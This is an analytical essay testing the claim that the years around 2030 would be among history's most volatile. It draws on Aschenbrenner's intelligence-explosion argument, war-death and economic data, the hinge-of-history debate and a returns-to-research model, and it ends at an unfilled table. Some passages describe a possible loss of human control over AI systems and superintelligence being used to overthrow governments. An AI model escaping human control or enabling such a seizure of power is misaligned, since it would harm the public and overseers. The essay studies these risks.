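# Would the years around 2030 be the most volatile in human history, and what would it take to forecast them?

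## What the claim says

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical sharp acceleration in artificial intelligence, in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems and advances that would have taken years arrive in months or less. The idea dates from the 1960s. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner made it the centre of a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* (2024). He had worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, on its Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. By the time the essay came out, he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) described the 165-page essay as a useful synthesis of what senior people in Silicon Valley were telling each other, but warned that it relied on "lots of speculation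 and projection".

At the end of the second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), Aschenbrenner wrote that the intelligence explosion and the time immediately after it would be "one of the most volatile, tense, dangerous, and wildest periods ever in human history". He added that by the end of the decade the world would "likely be in the midst of it".

He forecast the speed of the 2030s but not their course. He expected a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, but wrote in the same chapter that how it all plays out over the decade is "hard to predict (and a story for another time)". Two years later, Jack Clark (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Automating AI Research*, writing that if AI research becomes fully automatic, the world enters a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies automating that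 research.

Aschenbrenner wrote "one of the most", which is a weaker claim than "the most" because a period can be among the most volatile in history without being more volatile than the world wars. He used the weaker wording twice in the chapter. He was less careful just before the conclusion, where humanity is "rapidly plunged into the most extreme situation" it has ever faced. But "extreme" is vaguer than "volatile", and his final sentence keeps the hedge. The question of whether the years around 2030 would be the most volatile ever is therefore about a stronger claim than the one he made there.

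### AGI, superintelligence and the explosion

The term comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which Aschenbrenner and others date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. After making the first ultraintelligent machine, people would never need to invent anything else.

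Aschenbrenner put this passage at the head of his chapter but left out the end of Good's sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Good was not an alarmist, though. He opens his paper by declaring that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

I. J. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. A machine that can design a slightly better machine sets off an explosion only if the next improvement isn't so much harder to find that the added difficulty cancels the gain. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) allows for three outcomes when AI improves itself: successive systems may grow explosively more intelligent, progress may only speed up by a fixed multiple, or the gains may fizzle out. Which happens depends on how fast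 good ideas run out as research effort grows, and that can't be worked out from the meaning of the word "design".

Current definitions emphasize speed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. The 22 researchers who wrote it include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They concede in a note that defining the term precisely enough to detect an explosion is "tricky". Their main concern is a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which the acceleration comes from better algorithms, data and code alone while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. A company can use an improved AI system for AI research almost at once, but more chips usually require new factories, which take years to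 build. Aschenbrenner also describes a software-driven explosion.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, though writers differ on the level required. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires only the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Trent Kannegieter (2024), in a critique of Aschenbrenner for the legal publication Lawfare, took AGI to mean AI that can automate complex knowledge work at or above human level. The AGI that starts Aschenbrenner's explosion has to match expert AI researchers and engineers. The median human can't do AI research, so a company could in principle announce AGI by the DeepMind definition before it had anything that could start the explosion.

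Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues define it more strictly, as AI that reliably outperforms well-coordinated groups of tens of thousands of experts who have ten years to work on a single problem using the technology of 2010. They say that even this AI would not be omnipotent. It would still be limited by physics and the theory of computation, and nobody can be certain that it would cure ageing or build swarms of nanobots. This caution matters because the later parts of Aschenbrenner's argument depend heavily on what a superintelligence could do.

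### From automated research to too little time

The argument starts with AI research. A researcher reads papers, thinks of experiments, writes code, runs it and interprets the results, all on a computer, so AI doesn't need robots or any skill at laboratory biology to take over the job. Aschenbrenner thought, from simple extrapolation, that AI could easily match the best human researchers by the end of 2027. A laboratory with such a system could run many copies of it, perhaps equivalent to 100 million researchers by his estimate, compared with the few hundred people at a leading laboratory when he wrote. He expected the copies to work at ten times human speed, and later a hundred times.

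He expected the copies to make progress ten times faster, not a million times, because they would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments, which he called the most important bottleneck. A decade of progress in algorithms would then fit into a year and multiply effective computing power by 100,000 or more, about the size of the jump from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023). He likened that jump to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. The next jump would start from systems already as good as expert researchers.

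Parts of the job might be hard to automate for a while, so Aschenbrenner also gave a slower schedule. In that schedule, AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026/27, 3 or more in 2027/28, and more than 10 in 2028/29, when superintelligence arrives.

Next, explosive progress spreads beyond AI. Robotics is mainly a problem of algorithms, in his view, so the automated researchers would solve it after a few years' delay at most, and robots would then replace the AI-directed human workers in factories. Billions of superintelligent systems working on the other sciences would compress the technological progress of the twentieth century into less than a decade. Economic growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more, though he allowed that regulation and public resistance would slow it.

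He supported the point about growth with a table based on work by the economist Robin Hanson. It shows how long the world economy took to double in successive eras: 860 years under farming, 58 years once science and commerce came to dominate around 1730, and 15 years under industry from 1903. The last row is labeled "Superintelligence?" and dated 2030, with question marks for the doubling time.

The scientific advances would lead to new weapons. Aschenbrenner compared a military with superintelligence to a modern army facing a nineteenth-century brigade with horses and bayonets. He wrote that whoever controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the United States government, much as Cortés and about 500 Spaniards conquered an Aztec empire of several million.

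All this leaves people too little time to decide anything well. Aschenbrenner asked his readers to imagine the political crises and "man-made perils" of the whole twentieth century happening within a few years. The first hydrogen bomb came seven years after the first atomic bomb and was about a thousand times more powerful. In a footnote, he blames much of the perversity of the Cold War on planners who replaced atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs without rethinking their war plans. If a century of change were compressed into a decade, those seven years would shrink to about eight months, and planners would presumably read no faster than before. Under such pressure, people might hand decisions over to AI systems they don't understand, and he saw "a real possibility" of losing control of them.

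The support for this chain is uneven. Most of the chapter's arithmetic, and most of its replies to objections, concern the automation of AI research. Military advantage gets a bullet point and the promise of a later chapter. When he compares the period with the twentieth century, he assumes without argument that crises speed up in step with technology. That is far from obvious, since a coup may not take much longer than a cyberattack, but mobilising an army does. His conclusion is also more confident than the steps leading to it. He calls the rapid jump to superintelligence "strikingly plausible" and treats loss of control as a possibility, yet he states flatly that the period *will* be among the most volatile and dangerous in history. A series of plausible steps doesn't justify that certainty, unless the volatility would come even if some of the steps failed. Perhaps he believes it would,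 since he writes that the world must confront superintelligence whether the explosion takes less than a year or a few years, but he doesn't argue for it.

### Volatile, dangerous, influential, near

Earlier writers had also singled out their own era. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined in 1994 that many planets give rise to a species that discovers science and, "in a flash", acquires the means to destroy itself. In his account, some civilisations place limits on what they may do and survive this "time of perils", and the others perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 he wrote: "We live during the hinge of history." He thought that if people acted wisely over those centuries, humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period". William MacAskill, who collected these statements in *Are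 We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), points out that Parfit asserted the claim while discussing other things and never argued for it in his written work.

Parfit did not distinguish a dangerous period from a decisive one, though a period can be dangerous without being decisive. Aschenbrenner conflated four claims about the period: that it would be volatile (a great deal changes), dangerous (catastrophe is likely), influential (what people do then matters more than what they do at other times), and near (around 2030). The words "volatile" and "dangerous" are his own, and he gives the date in the next sentence. He implies the claim about influence when he insists on making "the right decisions", and when he argues in a later chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, that only a healthy lead for democratic allies would leave a margin for error.

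A period can be volatile without being especially dangerous. In Hanson's table, the doubling time of the world economy fell from 860 years to 58 when science and commerce took over from farming. This was one of the largest changes ever in how people live, but although the age had plenty of wars, the shift itself gave nobody the means to end civilisation. Volatility also covers good changes as well as bad ones, so a sudden abundance of medical cures would count. Chan and colleagues expect that an intelligence explosion could bring such cures forward by years or decades.

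A dangerous time isn't necessarily an influential one either. MacAskill considers a time when the risk of human extinction is high and nobody can do anything about it. If a large asteroid had been on course for the Earth in the year 1000, for example, the years before impact would have been very dangerous, though quiet until the last day, and nobody alive could have made any difference.

For influence without change, MacAskill offers someone in 1910 who knows what Hitler will go on to do, has the chance to talk him out of politics, and decides not to. This person alters nothing and still counts as highly influential, because MacAskill measures a time by how much good a given amount of money or effort *could* be expected to do if people spent it then. The measure depends on what people know as well as on what is at stake. (By this measure he finds it quite unlikely that the present is the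 most influential time ever, for reasons that bear on the comparison with other periods.)

High volatility may even reduce people's influence. If events during an explosion move too fast for anyone to think them through, the people living through it can't do much, and the influential time is just before it. Chan and colleagues come close to this view when they urge governments to prepare in advance because it may be too late to act once an explosion begins. Aschenbrenner's lead for democratic allies is also something to build up beforehand. If that is right, the years that matter most come before the most volatile ones, whereas Aschenbrenner's sentence puts both in the same period.

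The date is separate from the rest of the claim, and it could be wrong even if the rest is right. Parfit's dangerous period lasts for centuries. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that records AI predictions, quotes Good as thinking it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that doesn't weaken his reasoning about what such a machine could do. Kannegieter criticized Aschenbrenner's date in particular, arguing that the case for AGI's imminence rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. It is also possible that AGI will arrive soon without causing much volatility. Genewein and colleagues take seriously the prospect that AGI could arrive within a decade and turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, and slow enough for societies to adapt without great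 disruption.

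## Comparing the 2030s with earlier periods of upheaval

People usually compare decades by what happened in them, such as how many people died, how much output countries lost, and how many governments fell. Historians can estimate this *realised volatility*, though only roughly. A period also has a *hazard*, the chance of catastrophe that people faced at the time, whether or not the catastrophe happened.

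The expected death toll of a period can be very different from the actual one. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Enemy fire killed one man, an American reconnaissance pilot, so the month hardly shows up in the statistics. President Kennedy reportedly thought afterwards that the chance of war had been between one in three and even. If the chance was a more cautious one in ten, and such a war would have killed 300 million people (nobody knows), the expected toll of the crisis was 30 million, about double the death toll of the First World War.

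Hazard is a poor benchmark because it can't be measured in retrospect. A world that escaped a one-in-ten chance of disaster has no more damage to measure than one that escaped a one-in-a-thousand chance. The Cold War may well have been the most hazardous period so far, but its hazard can't be scored in a way that a sceptic would have to accept. Almost all the existing figures measure realised volatility instead, and the worst period differs from one measure to another.

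### Counting the dead

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected data on 565 armed conflicts from the years 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths, and compared the death tolls with estimates of world population. They estimate that no conflict has killed more than about 19 per cent of the people alive at the time. The table shows four of these conflicts, with shares calculated from the paper's figures. The last column applies each share to today's population of roughly 8.3 billion.

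| Conflict | Deaths: middle estimate (range) | Share of world population | Same share today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms, China, 220–280 | 38 million (36–40 million) | 19% | 1.6 billion |
| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 13 million (8–36 million) | 5.4% | 450 million |
| First World War, 1914–18 | 15 million (15–18 million) | 0.9% | 70 million |
| Second World War, 1939–45 | 73 million (48–85 million) | 3.2% | 260 million |

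Lists of wars leave out the Black Death, which is usually estimated to have killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the years around 1350. If about 80 million people then lived in Europe and about 390 million in the world (Cirillo and Taleb's figure for around 1300), Europe's dead alone were between 7 and 10 per cent of humanity. At today's population, the 2030s would need 570 to 850 million deaths to match that share. Matching the Three Kingdoms, the other of the two worst cases, would take 1.6 billion deaths, more than the population of India.

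The older figures don't deserve much trust. Cirillo and Taleb concede that the estimate of 13 million deaths in the An Lushan rebellion could be ten times too high. Historians long inferred the toll from a drop in the Chinese tax census, but part of that drop may have occurred because the rebellion left fewer officials to count people. The estimate for the Three Kingdoms may well have the same weakness, and its range seems too narrow for a third-century war.

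For judging a single decade, the annual death rate is a better guide than the total. The wars of the Three Kingdoms lasted sixty years by the dates in the table, or nearly a century if counted from 184, as Cirillo and Taleb do elsewhere in the paper, so they killed no more than 0.3 per cent of humanity a year. The Second World War killed about 0.5 per cent a year, and the Black Death between 1 and 2 per cent. By annual rate, the Black Death is the worst case by a wide margin, and the Second World War moves ahead of the Three Kingdoms.

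The Mongol conquests are hard to rank because their death toll depends on which campaigns are counted as one event. Some estimates put the deaths in the tens of millions, in the same class as the Black Death. But Cirillo and Taleb object that "Mongolian Invasions" is a label historians attach to many separate campaigns of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, and that adding them together creates a very large fictitious war. One remedy is to cut every long conflict into pieces of at most 25 years. That limit is arbitrary, as Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge when they ask why it should be 25 and not 17.

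Some researchers altogether reject measuring war deaths as a share of population. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, points out that dividing by world population assumes that everyone alive contributes equally to the violence, which implies that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen bloodier. World population has grown so much in 200 years that dividing by it nearly always shows a decline in violence, however deadly the wars were. This is a good objection when asking whether people have become more peaceful. It has less force when comparing how severe periods of upheaval were for the people living through them, because the share measures how likely they were to die of the violence.

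Clauset counts battle deaths, which armies record more carefully than anyone records civilian deaths, but this leaves out most of the dead. His data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and exclude civil wars. The Second World War again ranks first, with 16.6 million deaths, less than a quarter of Cirillo and Taleb's 73 million.

### Lost output and fallen governments

*Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (Barro and Ursúa, 2008) counts as an economic disaster any fall of at least 10 per cent, from peak to trough, in a country's real output or consumer spending per person. The Second World War accounts for 25 such collapses in output, averaging 36 per cent. Germany's output per person had dropped by 74 per cent by 1946. The First World War brought 27 collapses averaging 21 per cent, and the Great Depression 22 averaging 22 per cent. An article on the economic danger of swine flu from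 the American business programme Marketplace (2009) drew on a similar count and ranked the influenza of 1918–20 fourth, with 13 collapses.

Barro and Ursúa also measured volatility in the statistical sense, as the standard deviation of annual growth, which shows how widely a country's growth rate varies around its average. Across 32 countries, it averaged 4.8 percentage points in 1870–1913, 8.2 in 1914–47 and 3.4 in 1948–2006. This is the clearest evidence for treating the period from 1914 to 1945 as the modern benchmark, although most of the increase came from the rich countries. In the eleven sampled countries outside the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy states), the average rose only from 6.7 points to 7.0 between the first two periods.

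The true peak was probably higher than any of these numbers, because statistical offices stop working in the worst years and the data for those years tend to be missing. Barro and Ursúa left Malaysia and Singapore out of their main calculations because neither has figures for the Japanese occupation. They had also not yet assembled a usable series for Russia, which went through two world wars, a revolution and a civil war in this period.

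The same data are awkward for Aschenbrenner's argument, which infers turmoil from the speed of change. Output per person grew by 2.8 per cent a year after 1947, twice as fast as in 1914–47, and growth was less than half as volatile. The period when living standards changed fastest was also the calmest. It wasn't calm everywhere, since Barro and Ursúa count 24 collapses in output outside the OECD after the Second World War, compared with six inside it. But for half a century faster growth did not bring more turmoil overall, and anyone who expects it to do so in the 2030s has to explain why.

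Ranking periods by the number of states that fell produces yet another order. The First World War and its aftermath ended the Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires. Between 1989 and 1991 communist governments fell across eastern Europe and the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen countries. Few periods in modern history saw more governments disappear, although those three years rank near the bottom for deaths.

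### The speed of growth

Aschenbrenner's own comparison, the table of doubling times based on Robin Hanson's work, measures none of these things. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) modeled estimates of world output going back two million years as a series of steady exponential growth rates with jumps in between. In this model, the economy doubles at a constant pace for a long time while a small sector within it grows faster. When that sector becomes large enough to dominate, the pace of the whole economy jumps to match.

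The version that Aschenbrenner copied begins with hunting, when output doubled every 230,000 years. With farming, around 4700 BC, the doubling time fell to 860 years, so growth became more than 250 times faster. The doubling time later fell to 58 years, which was about 15 times faster, and then to 15 years, about four times faster again.

Hanson was less sure of this version than the table suggests. In his May 2000 revision, the row for 1730 is labeled only with two question marks, and he says it seems to serve only to smooth the curve between farming and industry. He preferred a fit with just three eras and a more gradual industrial transition. In that fit, the industrial economy has a natural doubling time of 6.3 years and doesn't fully take over until 2020, so the world has spent the past century in the middle of a single slow change. Both versions fit the data about equally well, but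 the data are bad. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the evidence on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor". In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built his own statistical model of long-run growth doubted that fancy mathematics gives more insight into such data than a verbal argument.

Aschenbrenner added the date in his table's last row, 2030. Hanson estimated when another jump might come by supposing that the industrial era would last for as many doublings of output as an earlier era had. The version of his model in the table gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on which earlier era is used. The last date relies on the growth of animal brains over 550 million years. His preferred version gives 1976, 1996 or 2072. One of those seven dates is close to 2030, and three have already passed without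 a jump. When he applied his preferred version to data ending in 1900, it placed the industrial takeover around 2060 instead of 2020, and he concluded that the model's timing is less reliable than its growth rates.

Ranking periods requires only the recent figures, which are much better than the older ones. *Hyperbolic growth* lists the doublings of world output since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years and the fastest took 15, from 1960 to 1975. Every doubling since has been slower. To double in less than 15 years, the world economy would have to grow by more than 4.7 per cent a year on average. MacAskill puts its recent rate at around 3.5 per cent. The 30 per cent a year that Aschenbrenner thinks possible would double output every 2.6 years and multiply it almost fourteenfold in a decade, compared with growth of about 60 per cent in a decade at the 1960–75 pace.

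The 2030s could far more easily become the most volatile period ever in speed than in mortality. An extra growth rate of a little over one percentage point, sustained for 15 years, would be enough to set the speed record. Only a catastrophe several times worse than the Second World War, relative to population, would set the mortality record. The records for economic disaster, set in 1914–47, would be harder to break than the speed record but easier than the mortality record.

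However, record economic growth is weak evidence that a period is the most volatile in history. The world economy has grown fastest so far between 1960 and 1975. Those years included the Cuban missile crisis, and many people found them turbulent, but no one ranks them above the 1940s for volatility. If AI raised world growth to only 6 per cent a year, the 2030s would break the record and might feel like a boom. Growth of 30 per cent could be more disruptive, since no society has experienced it, but whether it would cause instability depends on its effects on jobs, armies and governments, which can't be inferred from the doubling time alone.

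### Eighty years without a world war

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades after 1945 the Long Peace, and the psychologist Steven Pinker made them part of a larger case that violence has declined. Whether the absence of great wars in that period makes a new mortality record less likely depends on how the sizes of wars are distributed.

In the mid-twentieth century, the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that wars begin at random, at a constant average rate, and that their sizes follow a power law. Under a power law, very large wars are rare, but much less rare than everyday experience with other quantities would suggest. Clauset tested both rules on the 95 wars in his data and could not reject either. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, he estimates that the probability of a war of size *x* is proportional to *x* to the power −1.53. This means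 that about 30 per cent of the wars that kill 10,000 soldiers go on to kill 100,000, and about 30 per cent of those go on to kill a million.

To show how odd a power law is, Clauset imagines that the heights of Americans followed one, with the same average as now. Some 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. A person walking down a line of these people would pass very small ones for a long time and might wrongly conclude that tall people had died out.

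Cirillo and Taleb found an even longer line of this kind in 2,000 years of conflicts. The tail of their distribution is so heavy that the average number of deaths per conflict appears to be infinite. The average never settles down as more wars enter the data, because sooner or later one war outweighs all the others. But the true average must be finite, since a war can't kill more people than exist. They therefore used a logarithm to stretch the scale so that the world's population sits at infinity while smaller numbers hardly move. They then fitted the tail on the stretched scale and converted the result back. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people today, this gave an average of 37 million deaths, compared with 18 million in the recorded conflicts. History so far is too short to contain a representative number of the worst wars, so averaging over it will underestimate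 the danger.

Clauset then asked how surprising the Long Peace is. He defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten of them began between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. He kept the wars' starting dates but drew each war's size at random from the historical record, and repeated this many times to produce alternative histories in which the distribution of war sizes never changed. In 62 per cent of these histories, at least one 64-year stretch was as peaceful as the one after 1940, or more so. A cluster of large wars like the one around the world wars appeared in 11 per cent. The peace would have to last about another hundred years, at the same rate of large wars, before it could be distinguished from chance.

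The waiting times in Cirillo and Taleb's longer record support the same conclusion. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths have come on average 93 years apart. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of going sixty years without one is slightly more than half. Adjusting past deaths for population growth cuts the average wait to 35 years and the chance of such a gap to about 18 per cent, which is still unremarkable. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in his book *Only the Dead* (2019), likewise found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow into very large ones. People have mistaken a long peace for a decline in war before. *Forecasting* (2020), a long survey of forecasting methods, quotes the Victorian historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who had decided that wars were becoming less frequent because his country had just enjoyed nearly forty years of peace, which he called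 "unparalleled" in the affairs of the world.

None of this shows that the world is as dangerous as it was in 1914, because the tests are too weak to prove whether anything has changed. Clauset can rule out a dramatic shift after 1945 but not a modest one. Cirillo and Taleb wrote in 2015 that the data support neither the presence nor the absence of a structural change in violence. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), which has a chapter on the same work, makes the stronger claim that the risk of violent conflict "has not been decreasing", although the evidence had not improved.

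The statistics do provide a starting point for the 2030s. In Clauset's model, the chance of a war at least as deadly in battle as the Second World War is 43 per cent per century, or between 5 and 6 per cent per decade. That figure does not account for AI. It also leaves out the effect of nuclear weapons, which may make great wars less likely but would certainly make them worse. The largest possible war is deadlier than it used to be, even if ordinary wars are not. Cirillo and Taleb remark that a war in ancient Italy could not have harmed anyone in Australia, whereas people now have the means to kill the entire population of the world.

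### Does every generation think it is exceptional?

In the third century BC the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his king to conquer the rival states at once, telling him, "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages." MacAskill quotes this as an example of how easily people overrate their own time, because events around them are more vivid than those of other times. The example is imperfect, since the king took the advice and became the first emperor of a unified China. Still, the suspicion is reasonable. If people in every century have believed that theirs was the decisive one, a strong feeling that the 2030s will be exceptional is weak evidence that they will be.

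MacAskill turned the suspicion into an argument against Parfit's "hinge of history", which he reads as the claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. If humanity survives and settles even a small part of the galaxy, a trillion trillion people may be still to come. He says that, before looking at any evidence, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from everyone who will ever live. Their chance of being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. Extraordinary evidence could in principle overcome such odds. Even if only a hundred trillion people are to come, the evidence would have to multiply the odds by 10 million to raise the probability to one in ten. A decent medical trial multiplies the odds by about three, and the case for the hinge consists mostly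 of informal arguments.

He adds that the claim is "fishy" as well as improbable. If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, the sensible conclusion is that nobody shuffled the pack. Likewise, someone who concludes that he lives at the most important moment in history should first suspect his reasoning.

MacAskill's other argument is an induction from the past. An educated European in 1600 who wanted to improve the distant future did not know about most of the dangers to it, believed in witches and werewolves, and held moral views that now look appalling. He would have done better to save his money for people today. MacAskill thinks the same holds, less strongly, for someone in 1920 or 1970. If influence has kept rising along with knowledge, people in later centuries will probably have more influence than anyone does now.

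Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that the first argument addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought the present decisive because humanity might not survive it, but MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity survives and has trillions of descendants. If the size of the future is uncertain, the right way to find the chance of being among the top million is to calculate it for each possible future and then average the results. Short futures dominate that average. Dividing a million by the average number of people to come, which is enormous, is a mistake in arithmetic. If there is a 10 per cent probability that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, that possibility alone contributes 10 per cent of one in 7,700, or about one in 77,000. This is still small, but it is some thirteen orders of magnitude larger than MacAskill's figure.

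Mogensen objects that MacAskill's induction depends on a distinction between spending resources directly and investing them, which MacAskill never makes clear. People in the past shaped the values, abilities and opportunities of everyone who came after them, which looks like a great deal of influence unless one counts it as investment and excludes it. The induction therefore carries little weight.

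A separate doubt concerns Sagan's "time of perils". The idea matters only if the danger passes, whether because humanity grows wiser or because it spreads to other planets. MacAskill notes that if the risk stays high for ever, there isn't much of a future to protect. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think the present risk is very high need it to drop sharply soon, because otherwise surviving this century only exposes humanity to the dangers of the next. He finds the usual reasons for expecting such a drop unconvincing. MacAskill has a similar doubt about spreading to space, since a second planet would offer good protection from an asteroid but little from a hostile superintelligence.

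Most of this doesn't affect the claim about volatility. Calling the years around 2030 the most volatile *so far* compares them only with the past, so the claim doesn't depend on the trillion trillion people who may come later or on whether risk will eventually fall. If the 2040s turn out to be worse, the 2030s will still have been the most volatile period up to that point. Many periods can be the most volatile so far, and someone in 1942 would have had a decent case for saying it of their own time, but only one period can be the most influential in all of history.

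A much weaker form of the random-draw argument still holds. If decades were independent draws from one unchanging process, the chance that the latest of *n* decades sets a new record would be 1 in *n*. That is 1 in 500 over 5,000 years of recorded history, or 1 in 24 if we count only from 1800, on the grounds that industrial societies are different in kind. Cirillo and Taleb found that records among the deadliest conflicts have occurred at about the rate that independent draws from an unchanging process would predict. Mogensen mentions a backward-looking version for individuals, in which the chance of being among the million most influential of the 100 billion people who have lived so far is at most 1 in 100,000. That chance is lower, but it concerns a much more exclusive group than the inhabitants of one decade.

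The more often people see such evidence in unexceptional times, the less it should move these odds. In an earlier blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill supposed that people would have had strong-seeming evidence of living at the hinge in only one of the past hundred centuries, so such evidence would multiply the odds by 100. He called this conservative, and his own examples support that. He lists the times when Moses, the Buddha, Christ and Mohammed lived, as well as the Reformation, colonialism, early industrialisation and both world wars, and says there were countless others. If there were false alarms in ten of the hundred centuries, the factor would fall to 10.

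Applied to volatility, a factor of 100 raises 1 in 500 to about 17 per cent and 1 in 24 to about 81 per cent. A factor of 10 raises them to 2 per cent and 30 per cent. These are rough sums, but they show that the answer depends far more on which past periods are used for comparison, and how much weight the warning signs deserve, than on any general rule against thinking one's own time special. MacAskill's inductive argument against the hinge supports the case for volatility, because if the power to change the world has been rising with knowledge, each new period should tend to outdo the ones before it. Current growth is also unusually fast and can't last, since at 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, output would reach 10<sup>19</sup> times today's world economy for every atom in the galaxy. MacAskill regards this speed as the best argument for the hinge, because a society that invents things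 quickly is more likely to come upon dangerous inventions.

Bias is still a concern. In the 2019 post, MacAskill says that people have often overestimated the danger of new technologies, such as the train and the bicycle. But that record is a reason to look harder at how AI would cause the upheaval, which statistics from past centuries can't show.

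## How automated AI research could speed up AI progress

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on AI research speeding itself up through a feedback loop. A company uses AI systems to do research, which in effect enlarges its research staff. The larger staff builds a better system, and copies of that system join the staff. If the new copies are more capable or cheaper to run, the staff has in effect grown again before it starts on the next system.

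Chan and colleagues mention computer chips as an earlier example of this kind of loop, since chips run the software that engineers use to design better chips. But the engineers still had to do much of the work themselves, so faster chips sped up only part of it. If AI did nearly all the research, better AI would speed up nearly all of the next round of research.

### The size of the automated workforce

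The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 20 million. They divide the number of tokens OpenAI could generate in a day, about 10<sup>13</sup>, by the number needed to match one researcher's working day, about 500,000. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. The 500,000 figure is roughly how many tokens models generated on a benchmark of AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a working day. The tokens needed per day could be ten times more or fewer, so the range is 2 million to 200 million researchers.

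Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 million falls inside this range. The estimate is generous because it assumes that AI with an expert's skills would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that the company would use all its capacity for research and none for its customers. But even a hundredth of 20 million, or 200,000, would be many times the present staff.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

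A huge staff doesn't guarantee accelerating progress, because the remaining ideas may get harder to find faster than the staff grows. To compare the two effects, Chan and colleagues borrow an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> E<sup>λ</sup>

Here A is the quality of the AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If it is lower, the speed less than doubles, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers improves the software by the same percentage every year, and if β is positive, the percentage shrinks as the software gets better.

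Once AI does all the research, E depends on A. Software that needs half the computing power lets a company run twice as many copies on the same chips, so E is proportional to A. Chan and colleagues treat gains in ability the same way, as if software twice as good were worth twice as many researchers, and they admit that this is questionable. Writing E = kA and substituting gives

dA/dt = cA<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

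where c is a constant equal to k<sup>λ</sup>. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, cA<sup>λ−β</sup>. It rises as the software improves only if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the *returns to research effort*. It says roughly how many times the software doubles in quality each time the total research effort doubles. Above 1, each doubling of effort buys more than enough automated labour to pay for the next one.

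If A stands for efficiency alone, the equation describes a growing number of researchers whose intelligence stays the same. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### Diminishing returns

Researchers have to estimate λ and β from the history of AI research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields. The averages across the three are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes r about 1.39.

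Chan and colleagues work through an example with these averages. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, the time better software alone currently takes to double training efficiency. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. A tenfold increase in pace requires about 8.5 doublings, and nine doublings take about 17 months. At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

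If r is low enough, progress slows down. For computer vision, Ho and Whitfill's 90 per cent interval for r runs from 0.727 to 2.094. At the low end, with λ still at 1.40, β rises to 1.93 and each doubling takes about 44 per cent longer than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes six and a half months and the ninth takes seven years. The table shows the results for four values of r, with the same λ and first doubling time.

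| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Pace after nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
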